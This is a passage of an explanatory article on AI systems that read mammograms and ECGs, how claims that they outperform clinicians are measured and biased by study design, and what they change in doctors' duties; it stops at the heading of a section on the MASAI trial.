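# AI that outperforms clinicians in heart and cancer diagnosis, and what it changes in the clinicians' duties

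## How diagnostic accuracy is measured and what clinicians already owe their patients

Diagnostic AI systems analyze the results of a medical test, such as a breast X-ray or a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and give a score for how likely a disease is. They often also mark the part of the image that raised the score. Developers train them on large collections of past tests from patients whose outcomes were recorded. On some tasks in heart disease and cancer, these systems now outperform the clinicians in the same studies, and screening services in Denmark, Hungary and the United States already use them. The duties of the doctors who work with them developed when only people read these tests.

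In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, had a routine mammogram (a breast X-ray). The human readers cleared it, but an AI system called Mia, running in the background, flagged the same images as suspicious. Clinicians looked again, called her back and found a small cancer of intermediate grade. Her account appears in *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, the University of Aberdeen's announcement of results from the study she had joined.

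Cook's mammogram was one of 1,345 that the ordinary reading had cleared and the software had flagged. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran Mia on the mammograms of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland and showed its output to clinicians only in these 1,345 cases. The clinicians reviewed them all, recalled 55 women and diagnosed 11 cancers, so the ordinary reading had missed at least 11. But recalling all 1,345 women on the flag alone would have meant calling back another 1,290, and for most of these the clinicians found a harmless explanation, such as no notable change since the previous mammogram or a calcified blood vessel. Nobody will know how many of the 1,290 had cancer until the three-year follow-up is complete.

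*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a CT scan that a physician judges normal but in which an AI system detects an abnormality. It is unclear how anyone should respond. If the system is more accurate on average, what the clinician owes this particular patient depends partly on what "more accurate" means and partly on what the clinician already owed the patient.

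### Who reads the tests

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and about 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each one, usually radiologists, though some services also use specially trained radiographers. This is called double reading and is the usual practice in European screening. In some services the second reader can see the first reader's decision. When the two disagree, a further reader or a panel decides in a step called arbitration. Some services send every suspected cancer to arbitration, even when the readers agree. In the United States one radiologist normally reads alone. De Vries and colleagues give 59 seconds as the average for one reading. According to the University of Aberdeen, double reading misses about 20% of cancers. Only about one in five of the women recalled has cancer.

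An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually as twelve traces over ten seconds. The clinician caring for the patient, such as an emergency physician, paramedic or family doctor, normally reads it first. For decades, many machines have printed a computer interpretation at the top of the page, so clinicians have long had to decide how far to trust software. In many hospitals, a cardiologist confirms the reading later, sometimes after treatment has begun.

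An echocardiogram is an ultrasound film of the beating heart. A sonographer records the clips, measures the chambers and drafts a report. A cardiologist usually reviews the clips and signs the report, although in some services experienced sonographers report on their own. One of the main measurements is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. Two competent people who trace the ventricle in the same clip can get results that differ by several percentage points.

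### The measures of accuracy

To say whether a reader was right, researchers need a reference standard, meaning later or better evidence such as a biopsy, an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries) or years of follow-up. Against that standard a yes-or-no reading can come out in four ways. A true positive (TP) is a sick person whom the reader flagged, and a false negative (FN) a sick person whom the reader cleared. A true negative (TN) is a healthy person whom the reader cleared, and a false positive (FP) a healthy person whom the reader flagged. Three proportions follow:

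Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test or reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test or reader clears. Both start from whether the patient has the disease, which nobody knows at the time of reading. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that predictive value is more relevant in the clinic because it starts from the result. A woman with a flagged mammogram, for example, wants to know her chance of having cancer.

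That chance depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose 10,000 people attend screening for a disease that affects 6 in 1,000 of them, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Test negative | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 54/551, or just under 10%. Nine positive results in ten are false, although the test is right about 95% of the people who take it. The cause is the size of the healthy group, where a small error rate applied to 9,940 people swamps a high success rate applied to 60. In general, with prevalence p,

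PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100% increases the PPV to only 11%, while raising the specificity to 99% increases it to about 35%. The specificity has to exceed 99.4% before most positive results are correct. A test's PPV also varies between clinics with the prevalence of the disease. In *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024) describe a stool test for bowel cancer whose PPV is 16% where a tenth of the patients have the disease and 31% where a fifth do. They suggest that the first figure might justify only watchful waiting and the second a colonoscopy.

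Most AI systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUROC, or AUC) condenses the curve into one number:

AUROC = the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it (counting ties as half)

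An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it can be high even when the scores are useless for making a decision. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but the AUROC would not change. They conclude that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful.

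Another recommended measure, net benefit, weighs the benefit of true positives (TP) against the harm of false positives (FP). With N patients and a risk threshold t, it equals TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t). Many clinicians use the ADNEX model with a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly treated. Among 894 women, the model at that threshold gave 414 true positives and 164 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.44. Operating extensively on every woman would have scored 0.43. So a model with an AUROC of 0.91 added rather little at this threshold, in a group where almost half the women had cancer. The choice of threshold is a medical judgment about harm, and clinicians from different countries whom the developers consulted chose thresholds from 5% to 40%.

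### What "outperforms" can mean

A claim that an AI system outperforms clinicians is about average performance on one task, and it depends on which clinicians, threshold and reference standard were used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%, which was well within the five-point margin the researchers had agreed to accept. The system therefore flagged roughly 210 more cancers than the first reader, but also roughly 1,000 more healthy women. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm, though most people would probably accept the extra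 false alarms to find the extra cancers.

The first reader alone is the easiest comparison for the software, because screening services rely on two readers and arbitration. In this study the system also had higher sensitivity than both the second reader and the final consensus, which is stronger evidence than a comparison with a single reader.

The system's sensitivity was only 54% largely because the reference standard included cancers found after the original screening. The researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted three groups of cancers: 876 found at the original screening, 336 interval cancers (which came to light after a negative screen and before the next one was due) and 789 found at the next screening round. The system flagged about 91% of the first group and 25% of each of the other two. Some studies count only the first group, which would raise the system's sensitivity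 to 91.3%. That narrower standard also favours the human readers, because it includes a cancer only if they recalled the woman. Cancers that the system flagged but every reader missed would not count towards its sensitivity, and might even be recorded as false positives. The longer follow-up also has a drawback, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the first screen.

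At two London services, the researchers set the threshold from data gathered around 2016 and ran the software silently in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was still 0.98, so the software ranked women as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the newer images and patients. The researchers had to change it after about two weeks.

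Averages also don't show which patients gain and which lose. When Kelly and colleagues simulated a human reader paired with the system, the pair found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed and missed 40 that the two humans had found. The pair clearly did better overall, but two human readers were better for those 40 women. Mia's results also leave out some women entirely, because its exclusion criteria kept it from reading about 10% of the examinations in Grampian.

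A comparison between AI and clinicians must also be fairly designed. QUADAS-C, a 2021 checklist for studies that compare two tests, includes checks on whether both tests were given to the same patients or to randomly assigned groups, and whether those who interpreted one test were blind to the result of the other. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* lists model against clinician among the comparisons QUADAS-C covers. Figures taken from separate studies do not meet these criteria. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, warn against comparing such figures directly because the patients, imaging protocols and reference standards differ.

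### Where an AI system sits in the pathway

The same software can be used in different roles, and the clinician's part changes with the role. In its most limited role, the software screens incoming scans for signs of conditions such as bleeding in the brain or a clot in the lung, and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A clinician still reads every scan, and the main danger is delay for a patient whose scan the software wrongly ranks low.

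In a second role, the software marks findings on the image with boxes, colours or a heat map, and the clinician accepts or rejects each mark and issues the report. This is called AI-assisted reading. The clinician still makes the decision but sees the software's output first, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny.

In double reading, the software can also take a third role, replacing one of the two readers. Kelly and colleagues modelled this arrangement, with human arbitration when the software's result differed from the remaining reader's. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 60%, which offset part of the saved work. De Vries and colleagues modelled a more cautious variant, in which the software replaces the second reader only when its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall the woman.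 They also ran Mia live as an extra reader after the usual two, the arrangement that caught Cook's cancer. Other programmes use the software's risk score to decide whether a mammogram gets one human reader or two.

The last role is AI alone, where the output is final for that case and no clinician reviews it. In all 17 arrangements in the Grampian study, at least one person still read every mammogram. Obuchowicz and colleagues report that a physician still made the final decision in every deployment they reviewed.

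### The duties that predate AI

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the UK, and its guidance, *Good medical practice*, sets out duties that most systems of medical ethics also require. It says doctors must be competent in all aspects of their work, recognise the limits of their competence and keep their knowledge and skills up to date. They must also monitor their own performance and take part in audits. For radiologists, this has always included knowing how often their readings are wrong.

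Professional guidance requires doctors to provide a good standard of care, and the law imposes a duty of reasonable care, whose breach can amount to negligence. Under the guidance, doctors must base treatment on the best available evidence, their clinical judgment and an assessment of the individual patient, including the patient's history, needs and values. Before AI, these requirements seldom conflicted over the reading of a scan, because the doctor's own reading was usually the best evidence available. They can conflict when an AI system reads the scan more accurately than the doctor.

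Doctors are accountable for their decisions, which means they must be able to explain and justify them afterwards. Drabiak (2022) writes in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* that physicians in the United States owe patients loyalty, truthfulness, confidentiality and reasonable care, and that machines have none of these duties.

The GMC's *Delegation and referral* requires doctors who delegate work to be confident that the colleague has the knowledge, skills and training for the task, or will have adequate supervision. They must also give clear instructions and encourage questions. Doctors who delegate properly remain accountable for the decision to delegate, their instructions and the steps they took to keep the patient safe. They are not accountable for what the colleague then does, which is the colleague's own responsibility.

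Checking that an AI system is fit for a task resembles checking that a junior doctor is, but using the system is not delegation as the guidance defines it. Delegation means asking a colleague to take responsibility, and software cannot take any. It has no professional registration to lose, and unless its designers have built in a warning, it will score an unfamiliar image just as it would a familiar one. The share of accountability that would pass to a human colleague therefore has to go to the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer, and the guidance on delegation does not specify which.

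Finally, patients are entitled to know who is looking after them. The GMC says doctors should tell patients if another colleague or service will provide part of their care, and explain why. Whether a program that reads a mammogram counts as a "service" is debatable. In Aberdeen, a sign in the waiting room told women about the AI project and that they could opt out, and 93 did. Cook, who did not opt out, says her recall letter suggested that the first images might have been unclear, and that she learned at the clinic that the software had prompted the recall.

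## Comparisons of AI and specialists on stored scans and heart tracings

Most claims that an AI system outperforms clinicians come from studies of stored test results. Researchers run the software on scans or tracings from patients whose outcomes they already know, then compare its answers with clinicians' answers. These studies don't change any patient's care, so they are cheap and safe and can cover tens of thousands of people. But someone has to choose the stored cases, and the clinicians in the comparison either work under artificial conditions or made their decisions years ago.

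### How a reader study is built

In a reader study, clinicians and an AI system interpret the same stored cases. The researchers first use the reference standard to determine which patients had the disease. They then give the cases, without the original reports, to the clinicians, who usually see little besides the images. Each clinician calls every case positive or negative, or scores how suspicious it looks. The AI system then runs on the same files, none of which should have been in its training data.

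Screening finds too few cancers for a random sample to be practical, so researchers add cancer cases until these make up a tenth or even half of the set. They call this enrichment. In principle, it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged but raises the positive predictive value far above what it would be in a clinic. It may also lead readers to call more cases positive because they expect a lot of disease.

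Varying the threshold on the software's score produces an ROC curve, while a reader's yes-or-no decisions produce a single point on the same graph. To compare them fairly, researchers can set the threshold so that the software's specificity equals the readers' and then compare their sensitivities. If the software's sensitivity is higher, it finds more cancers without more false alarms.

Other studies compare the software with the decisions clinicians made at the time, so they need no volunteers. Kelly and colleagues did this with NHS readers, whose ordinary work had real consequences for the women whose scans they read. However, decisions in ordinary care also determine who has a biopsy or an angiogram, so the reference standard partly depends on the clinicians it is used to assess.

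### Cancer on stored scans

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) describes an early comparison between a Google mammography system and six American radiologists, who read 500 mammograms. The system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than the radiologists' average. In 2024, the PI-CAI study compared an AI system with 62 radiologists on 400 prostate MRI scans. The system had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.86 for the radiologists.

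PI-CAI also compared the system with the reports that radiologists had written for 1,000 patients in ordinary practice, and in this comparison the system no longer outperformed the radiologists. At equal sensitivity, both had a specificity of about 69%, and the researchers could not confirm that the system was non-inferior (no worse than the radiologists by more than a margin fixed in advance). One likely reason the system lost its advantage is that radiologists in ordinary practice know the patient's history, are used to their own scanners and can discuss difficult scans with colleagues. Reader studies without these conditions can underestimate how well clinicians perform.

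In mammography, by contrast, the software in the study by Kelly and colleagues still outperformed ordinary practice. It flagged only 25% of the interval cancers, though, and other studies report very different figures. A 2026 review by Javier Galvan, Tiffany Yu and colleagues, summarised in UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, found that AI systems had identified from about 5% to 78% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. DenseBreast-info, an educational website on breast density, gives a range of 27% to 58%.

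Much of this spread probably comes from the threshold. The Radiological Society of North America reports on a test of Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. The researchers ran it on mammograms that two British screening centres had cleared between 2014 and 2016. Of the women whose mammograms were cleared, 524 later developed an interval cancer.

| Women flagged (highest scores) | Interval cancers among them | Share of all 524 |
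|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19 | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 76 | 14.5% |
| Top 10% | 137 | 26.1% |
| Top 20% | 222 | 42.4% |

With the same model and the same set of cancers, changing the threshold for flagging women raises the percentage of interval cancers detected from 4% to 42%. Reaching 42% requires flagging the top 20%, or 200 women in every 1,000. On average, 1.7 of those 200 have an interval cancer, so a service would have to examine nearly 120 women further for each one it found. The percentage of interval cancers detected therefore means little without the percentage of women flagged.

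The detection rate also depends on which cancers are counted. Some interval cancers grow quickly and leave no trace on the earlier mammogram, while others are visible once a radiologist knows where to look. Suppose that 30 of 100 interval cancers are visible in hindsight, and that the software flags 24 of these and 6 of the other 70. It has found 80% of the visible cancers but only 30% of all of them. UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* reports on an earlier study that included "mammographically visible" cancers as a category and estimated that AI could reduce interval cancers by 30%. The study covered nearly 185,000 mammograms, and the software flagged 90% of the cancers that radiologists had missed through a reading error.

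Britain screens every three years, which leaves more time for new cancers to appear between screenings, so the same software would probably score higher in a country that screens every year. Galvan and colleagues also point to differences in imaging technology, the definition of an interval cancer and the AI systems used. Researchers have studied only a few of these systems in this way.

Even a reliable figure would overstate the benefit to patients. In studies of stored mammograms, a flag counts as a success if the woman later had cancer. In a clinic, a radiologist also has to agree that something is there, and in Grampian the clinicians dismissed most of Mia's flags. If nothing is visible, it is unclear what the clinician should do next. In one study in the UCLA review, 39.4% of the women who developed an interval cancer had the highest AI risk score on their last clear mammogram, and 23.1%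 already had it three screening rounds before diagnosis. Calling in every woman with that score might find some cancers earlier, but it would also lead to false alarms and to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Only a trial such as MASAI, in Sweden, can show whether interval cancers become rarer.

### Reading tracings for a blocked artery

When a blocked coronary artery causes a heart attack, doctors need to reopen the artery at once. An emergency doctor or paramedic who suspects a blockage activates the catheter laboratory, which means calling in the team that threads a thin tube into the arteries to find and clear the blockage. They usually do this when they see ST elevation, an upward shift of one segment of the ECG, measured in millimetres. A heart attack with this sign is called an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI.

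ST elevation is an unreliable sign of a blocked artery. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled estimate that the millimetre criteria for ST elevation catch only 43.6% of blocked arteries. Thickened heart muscle, old heart attacks and other conditions can also cause ST elevation without a blockage. Some cardiologists therefore prefer the term occlusion myocardial infarction for any heart attack caused by an artery that needs reopening at once, whatever the ECG shows.

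AI models have outscored doctors on stored heart tracings for several years. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes a model by Chang and colleagues that detected STEMI with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.898 for cardiologists, 0.820 for emergency physicians and 0.765 for internists. But the researchers had not confirmed the heart attacks by angiography, so the model's score may partly reflect how well it reproduced diagnoses made from the ECG itself.

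Queen of Hearts, a model from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, was trained instead on ECGs from patients whose arteries cardiologists had examined by angiography. It gives each ECG a score from 0 to 1 and normally reports an occlusion at 0.5 or above. Shroyer, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared it with 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists from a hospital system in San Antonio, Texas. According to REBEL EM, an emergency medicine website, each doctor looked at 18 ECGs and said whether they would activate the laboratory. Nine of the ECGs came from patients with a blocked artery but no classic ST elevation, and nine from patients with a pattern that imitates a blockage.

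| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 59% | 72% |
| Cardiologists | 51% | 80% |
| Queen of Hearts | 89% | 89% |

The finding that the doctors miss many unusual occlusions deserves to be taken seriously, because they were experienced (a median of 7 years in practice for the emergency physicians and 15 for the cardiologists) and the reference standard included angiography, blood tests and follow-up. The software's figures are much less certain. Its 89% means eight right out of nine in each group, and one more error in a group would have lowered that group's figure to 78%. A standard 95% confidence interval for eight out of nine runs from about 52% to almost 100%.

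The researchers also chose the 18 ECGs by hand because they were difficult, and half showed a blocked artery, a far higher share than among ordinary patients with chest pain. If only 3% of patients had a blocked artery, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 89% would have a positive predictive value of about 20%. Many real patients would have easier tracings, on which both the software and the doctors should do better, but these 18 cannot be used to estimate by how much. For all but one tracing, the doctors knew only that someone suspected a blocked artery. At work they would have known the patient's age and symptoms, and could have repeated the ECG ten minutes later.

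### A sample made of activations

Larger studies use hospital records instead of hand-picked tracings. Herman, Mumma and colleagues applied the Queen of Hearts software to the first ECGs of 1,032 patients with suspected STEMI at three American hospitals. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), angiography and blood tests confirmed a heart attack in 601 patients. The software detected 553 of them (92%) on the first ECG, while standard triage detected 427 (71%).

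These figures cover only the 1,032 patients for whom clinicians had already activated the catheter laboratory, so they leave out anyone whose heart attack clinicians missed altogether. The 71% is therefore the share that clinicians recognised on the first tracing among the heart attacks they eventually recognised, not among all heart attacks. The 174 patients whose heart attacks they did not recognise on the first tracing also reached the laboratory, perhaps because of a later tracing or continuing pain. The software's 92% also excludes the missed patients, whose tracings are probably harder to read.

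The selection also makes the clinicians' false alarms look more frequent than they were. Suppose the 1,032 activations came from 10,000 patients with chest pain, 700 of whom had a blocked artery.

| | Blocked artery | No blocked artery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory activated | 601 | 431 | 1,032 |
| Laboratory not activated | 99 | 8,869 | 8,968 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Across all 10,000 patients, the clinicians' specificity is 8,869/9,300, or 95%. But a study of activations includes only the top row, which contains all their false alarms and none of the patients they correctly kept out of the laboratory. In that row, the clinicians' final decisions would have a specificity of zero. The published figure for standard triage is 29%, presumably because the researchers judged it on the first tracing alone.

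The comparison favors the software because it wasn't used to choose the patients. It can rule out some of the clinicians' false alarms, but nobody knows how many new ones it would raise among the 8,869 patients whom the clinicians correctly did not flag. In this example, flagging just 4% of them would add 355 false alarms and cancel out the software's advantage.

The published false-alarm rates are also easy to misread. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) gives 8% for the software and 42% for standard triage, next to a specificity of 81% for the software. CRTonline (2025), a cardiology news site, gives the software's count as 34 of the 431 patients without a confirmed heart attack, or 7.9%. That would make its specificity 92%, not 81%. The numbers agree only if the 7.9% is a share of all 1,032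 patients:

7.9% of 1,032 patients ≈ 82 false positives

82 / 431 ≈ 19% of the patients without a confirmed heart attack

100% − 19% = 81% specificity

CRTonline's confidence interval of 6.4% to 9.6% supports this reading, because that is the width to expect from 1,032 patients. With 431, it would run from roughly 5.5% to 10.5%. Likewise, the 41.8% for standard triage is 431/1,032, the share of all activations that turned out to be false. So the software would have flagged about 82 of the 431 patients whom clinicians sent to the laboratory unnecessarily. That is a large reduction, but among patients whom clinicians had already misjudged. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, adds that the gains are modelled rather than observed, because the software ran only after the event.

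Cooper and colleagues studied 304 activations at a hospital in Houston and were more careful in their conclusions. They say that such a sample does not allow a valid comparison between the sensitivity of the software and that of routine care, so they instead compared Queen of Hearts with the millimetre criteria for ST elevation. The software had a sensitivity of 89.2%, against 68.3% for the criteria, and a specificity of 72.9%, against 51.7%. The two disagreed in 100 cases, and the software was right in 82 of them.

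Of the 118 false alarms in Houston, the software correctly classified 86 as having no occlusion. It was right in 15 of 17 false alarms involving thickened heart muscle, but in only 9 of 16 after a cardiac arrest. It missed 20 of the 186 patients who had an occlusion. If the hospital had cancelled activations whenever the software found no occlusion, it would have spared 86 people an emergency call-out but risked delaying treatment for 20 who needed it. Most doctors would find that unacceptable, since a delay can cause permanent heart damage or death. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the software can help with the decision but should not be a stand-alone test.

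The Houston result is also weaker independent confirmation of the larger study than it seems, because the two studies probably share many patients. According to CRTonline, Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center in Houston was one of the three hospitals in the larger study, which covered January 2020 to May 2024. Cooper and colleagues worked at Memorial Hermann and used activations from 2022 and 2023.

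### Patients without ST elevation

A study in Bolzano, Italy, enrolled 1,490 patients as they arrived, rather than from old records. They had symptoms of a possible heart attack but no ST elevation, so a sample of activations would mostly leave them out. The researchers used an AI smartphone app to analyse each patient's first ECG. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced that the app had correctly identified occlusions in 84% of cases, compared with 42% for human ECG interpretation.

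The figures of 84% for the software and 42% for the clinicians are positive predictive values, not detection rates, as Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract of *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*. The software flagged 108 patients, of whom 91 (84%) had an occlusion. It missed another 27 patients with occlusions, so its sensitivity was 91/118, or 77%. The clinicians' figure comes from the 283 patients who had an angiogram, of whom 118 (42%) had an occlusion.

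Clinicians referred patients for angiography after blood tests had confirmed a heart attack by showing a rise in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Guidelines recommend an angiogram for many such patients whether or not anyone suspects a complete blockage (an occlusion). The 42% therefore does not measure how well doctors read ECGs, and counting the 165 patients who had no occlusion as human errors treats correct referrals as false alarms.

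The reference standard also depends on the clinicians' pathway, which is itself under comparison. The other 1,207 patients had no angiogram because their troponin was normal or stable, and the researchers counted them as free of occlusion. This is verification bias, which arises when earlier results determine which patients receive the definitive test. If one of these patients did have an occlusion, clearing the patient would count as correct for both the clinicians and the software, and a flag from the software would count as an error. Troponin is a good test, so there are probably few such cases. But the clinicians' pathway could not miss an occlusion in this study, because the researchers looked for occlusions only in the patients it selected.

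The study does support a narrower claim, that the software could realistically lead to earlier treatment for some patients with occlusions. The software found 91 of the 118 known occlusions from the first ECG, before any troponin result. It raised false alarms for 17 of the 1,372 other patients, or about 1.2%, well below the 4% that would have cancelled its advantage in the example above. It missed the other 27 occlusions, so a negative result is no reason to stop investigating.

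### Heart disease that cardiologists do not look for on an ECG

Structural heart disease covers faults in the heart's valves, walls and chambers, including weak pumping. The standard test for it is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. EchoNext, a model from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, uses an ordinary ECG to estimate whether a patient is likely to have the disease and should have an echocardiogram. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) reports that the model was 77% accurate on 3,200 ECGs, while 13 cardiologists were 64% accurate. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that the cardiologists' accuracy rose to 69% when they could see the model's score.

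The cardiologists worked without a medical history or a physical examination, as ICNS notes. Their absence matters more here than with a suspected heart attack, because a doctor often suspects a faulty valve after hearing a murmur. The task was also unfamiliar to the cardiologists. Pierre Elias, who led the development of EchoNext, told Physics World that medical school had taught him that an ECG cannot reveal heart failure or valve disease. The comparison shows that the model extracts information that cardiologists cannot see in the tracing, but not that they fail at something they normally do. The model's relevance to their duties depends on whether it leads them to order better-chosen echocardiograms.

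Using patient records, the developers ran EchoNext on the ECGs of about 85,000 patients, of whom 9% had a high-risk score. Of these, 55% later had their first echocardiogram, and almost three-quarters of those scans found disease, about twice the usual rate for a first scan. The other 45% never had one, so nobody knows how many were ill. Doctors presumably ordered scans for the patients who seemed sickest, so disease was probably less common among the rest. Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* announces that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since approved the tool.

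### Other hospitals and other patients

An AI system can perform well where its developers trained it and worse elsewhere, because machines, patients and local definitions of disease differ. A test at an outside hospital is therefore stronger evidence than a test on held-back cases from the original hospital. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version of EchoNext, on the records of 45,878 patients at an outside hospital in Boston.

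The AUROC was modestly lower in Boston (0.790) than on the New York test set (0.820). The drop was larger for some individual diseases. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, the AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.783. It was similar for men and women and across the recorded racial groups, but it declined with age, from 0.773 in patients under 65 to 0.732 in those 80 and over. Structural heart disease was most common in this oldest group, affecting almost 70% of them.

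Otabor and colleagues also checked calibration, which is whether about 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the disease. The overall score for any structural disease was close to correct, but the scores for individual diseases were far too high. For example, the average predicted risk of fluid around the heart was 39%, while 0.6% of patients had it. The same error appeared on the New York test set, so the move to Boston did not cause it. A doctor who read these scores as probabilities would alarm many patients unnecessarily.

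The correction is simple. If p is the model's score and π is the share of patients in the training data who had the disease, the corrected score p′ follows from

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(π / (1 − π))

A score of 40% for a disease that affected 5% of the training patients corresponds to a corrected risk of about 3.4%. The formula lowers all the scores for a disease without changing their order, so the AUROC does not change. It needs no local data, although recalibration on Boston patients worked better for some diseases.

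Even this careful test used a selected sample. Every patient had been referred for an echocardiogram, and 47% had structural disease. No cardiologists took part, so the test cannot show whether the model would still outperform them in Boston.

The best evidence that Queen of Hearts' results don't depend on selected cases comes from a study of consecutive patients at outside hospitals. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026) covers every activation for suspected STEMI at three centres in the American Midwest from 2018 to 2022, except those a cardiologist had cancelled and the 5% with a missing ECG. Neither the 2,523 remaining patients nor the hospitals had contributed to the model's training. Among the 2,076 patients with a heart attack and an identifiable culprit (the narrowed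 or blocked artery that caused it), the model's sensitivity was 93.8%, and it was about the same in women and men. The earlier study found a similar sensitivity of 92%. This agreement makes it unlikely that the high sensitivity comes from a lucky choice of hospital.

The specificity is less certain. Sharkey and colleagues report 79.7%, based on only 133 patients, who had neither raised troponin nor a culprit artery. They left out 314 patients who had raised troponin but no culprit, for example because stress had temporarily weakened the heart muscle. The software flagged 193 of them. Herman, Mumma and colleagues required both a culprit and positive blood tests to confirm a heart attack, so under their definition these 314 would count as negatives and specificity would fall to 51% (227/447). It would be harsh to count all 193 flags as errors, because such patients often need an angiogram anyway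 to rule out a blockage. Still, a hospital that wants fewer emergency call-outs should not plan on a specificity of 80%.

The model also misses many heart attacks in patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring that distorts the ECG. Sharkey and colleagues found that it detected only 20 of 35. In Houston it had correctly cleared all seven false alarms in patients with the same fault. The two results suggest that the model tends to call these tracings negative, which is dangerous when the patient does have an occlusion. The American College of Cardiology's account of the three-hospital study had described performance as consistent across difficult subgroups.

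A cardiologist re-examined the tracings of the 128 patients whom the software had missed in the Midwest and found a pattern that justified activation in 81. The cardiologist knew that each patient had a culprit artery, so a doctor reading the tracings at the time would probably have identified fewer. Even so, the software evidently missed some heart attacks that a trained reader could have caught, and clinicians can find some of these by checking its negative results.

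Many of these studies come from people with a stake in the product. Robert Herman, lead author of the three-hospital study and second author of the Midwestern one, co-founded Powerful Medical and is its chief medical officer. Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, who co-wrote the Midwestern study and also worked on the San Antonio comparison, consult for the company and hold stock options in it. In Houston, the company ran the software itself, without access to the clinical results. People who gain from a good result therefore often made the choices that most affected it, such as which patients to exclude and what counts as a false alarm. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and developers often know best how to run their own system.

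Enrolling consecutive patients and testing at outside hospitals reduce the risk that researchers picked easy cases or tested the model on its own training data. These methods do not close the gap in the activation studies, because every patient in the Midwest data had also prompted an activation. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge this and describe patients who never met the STEMI criteria as a large and important group that still needs study. The software may also be less accurate for these patients. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, a meta-analysis of several models, found substantially higher accuracy for heart attacks with ST elevation than for those without, which clinicians most often miss on the ECG.

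## Trials and routine use in cancer screening

A screening service has to use the software to learn how women fare once radiologists act on its output, counting the cancers found, the false alarms, and the cancers diagnosed later. The first randomised trial to do this was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in Sweden's national screening programme.

### The MASAI trial

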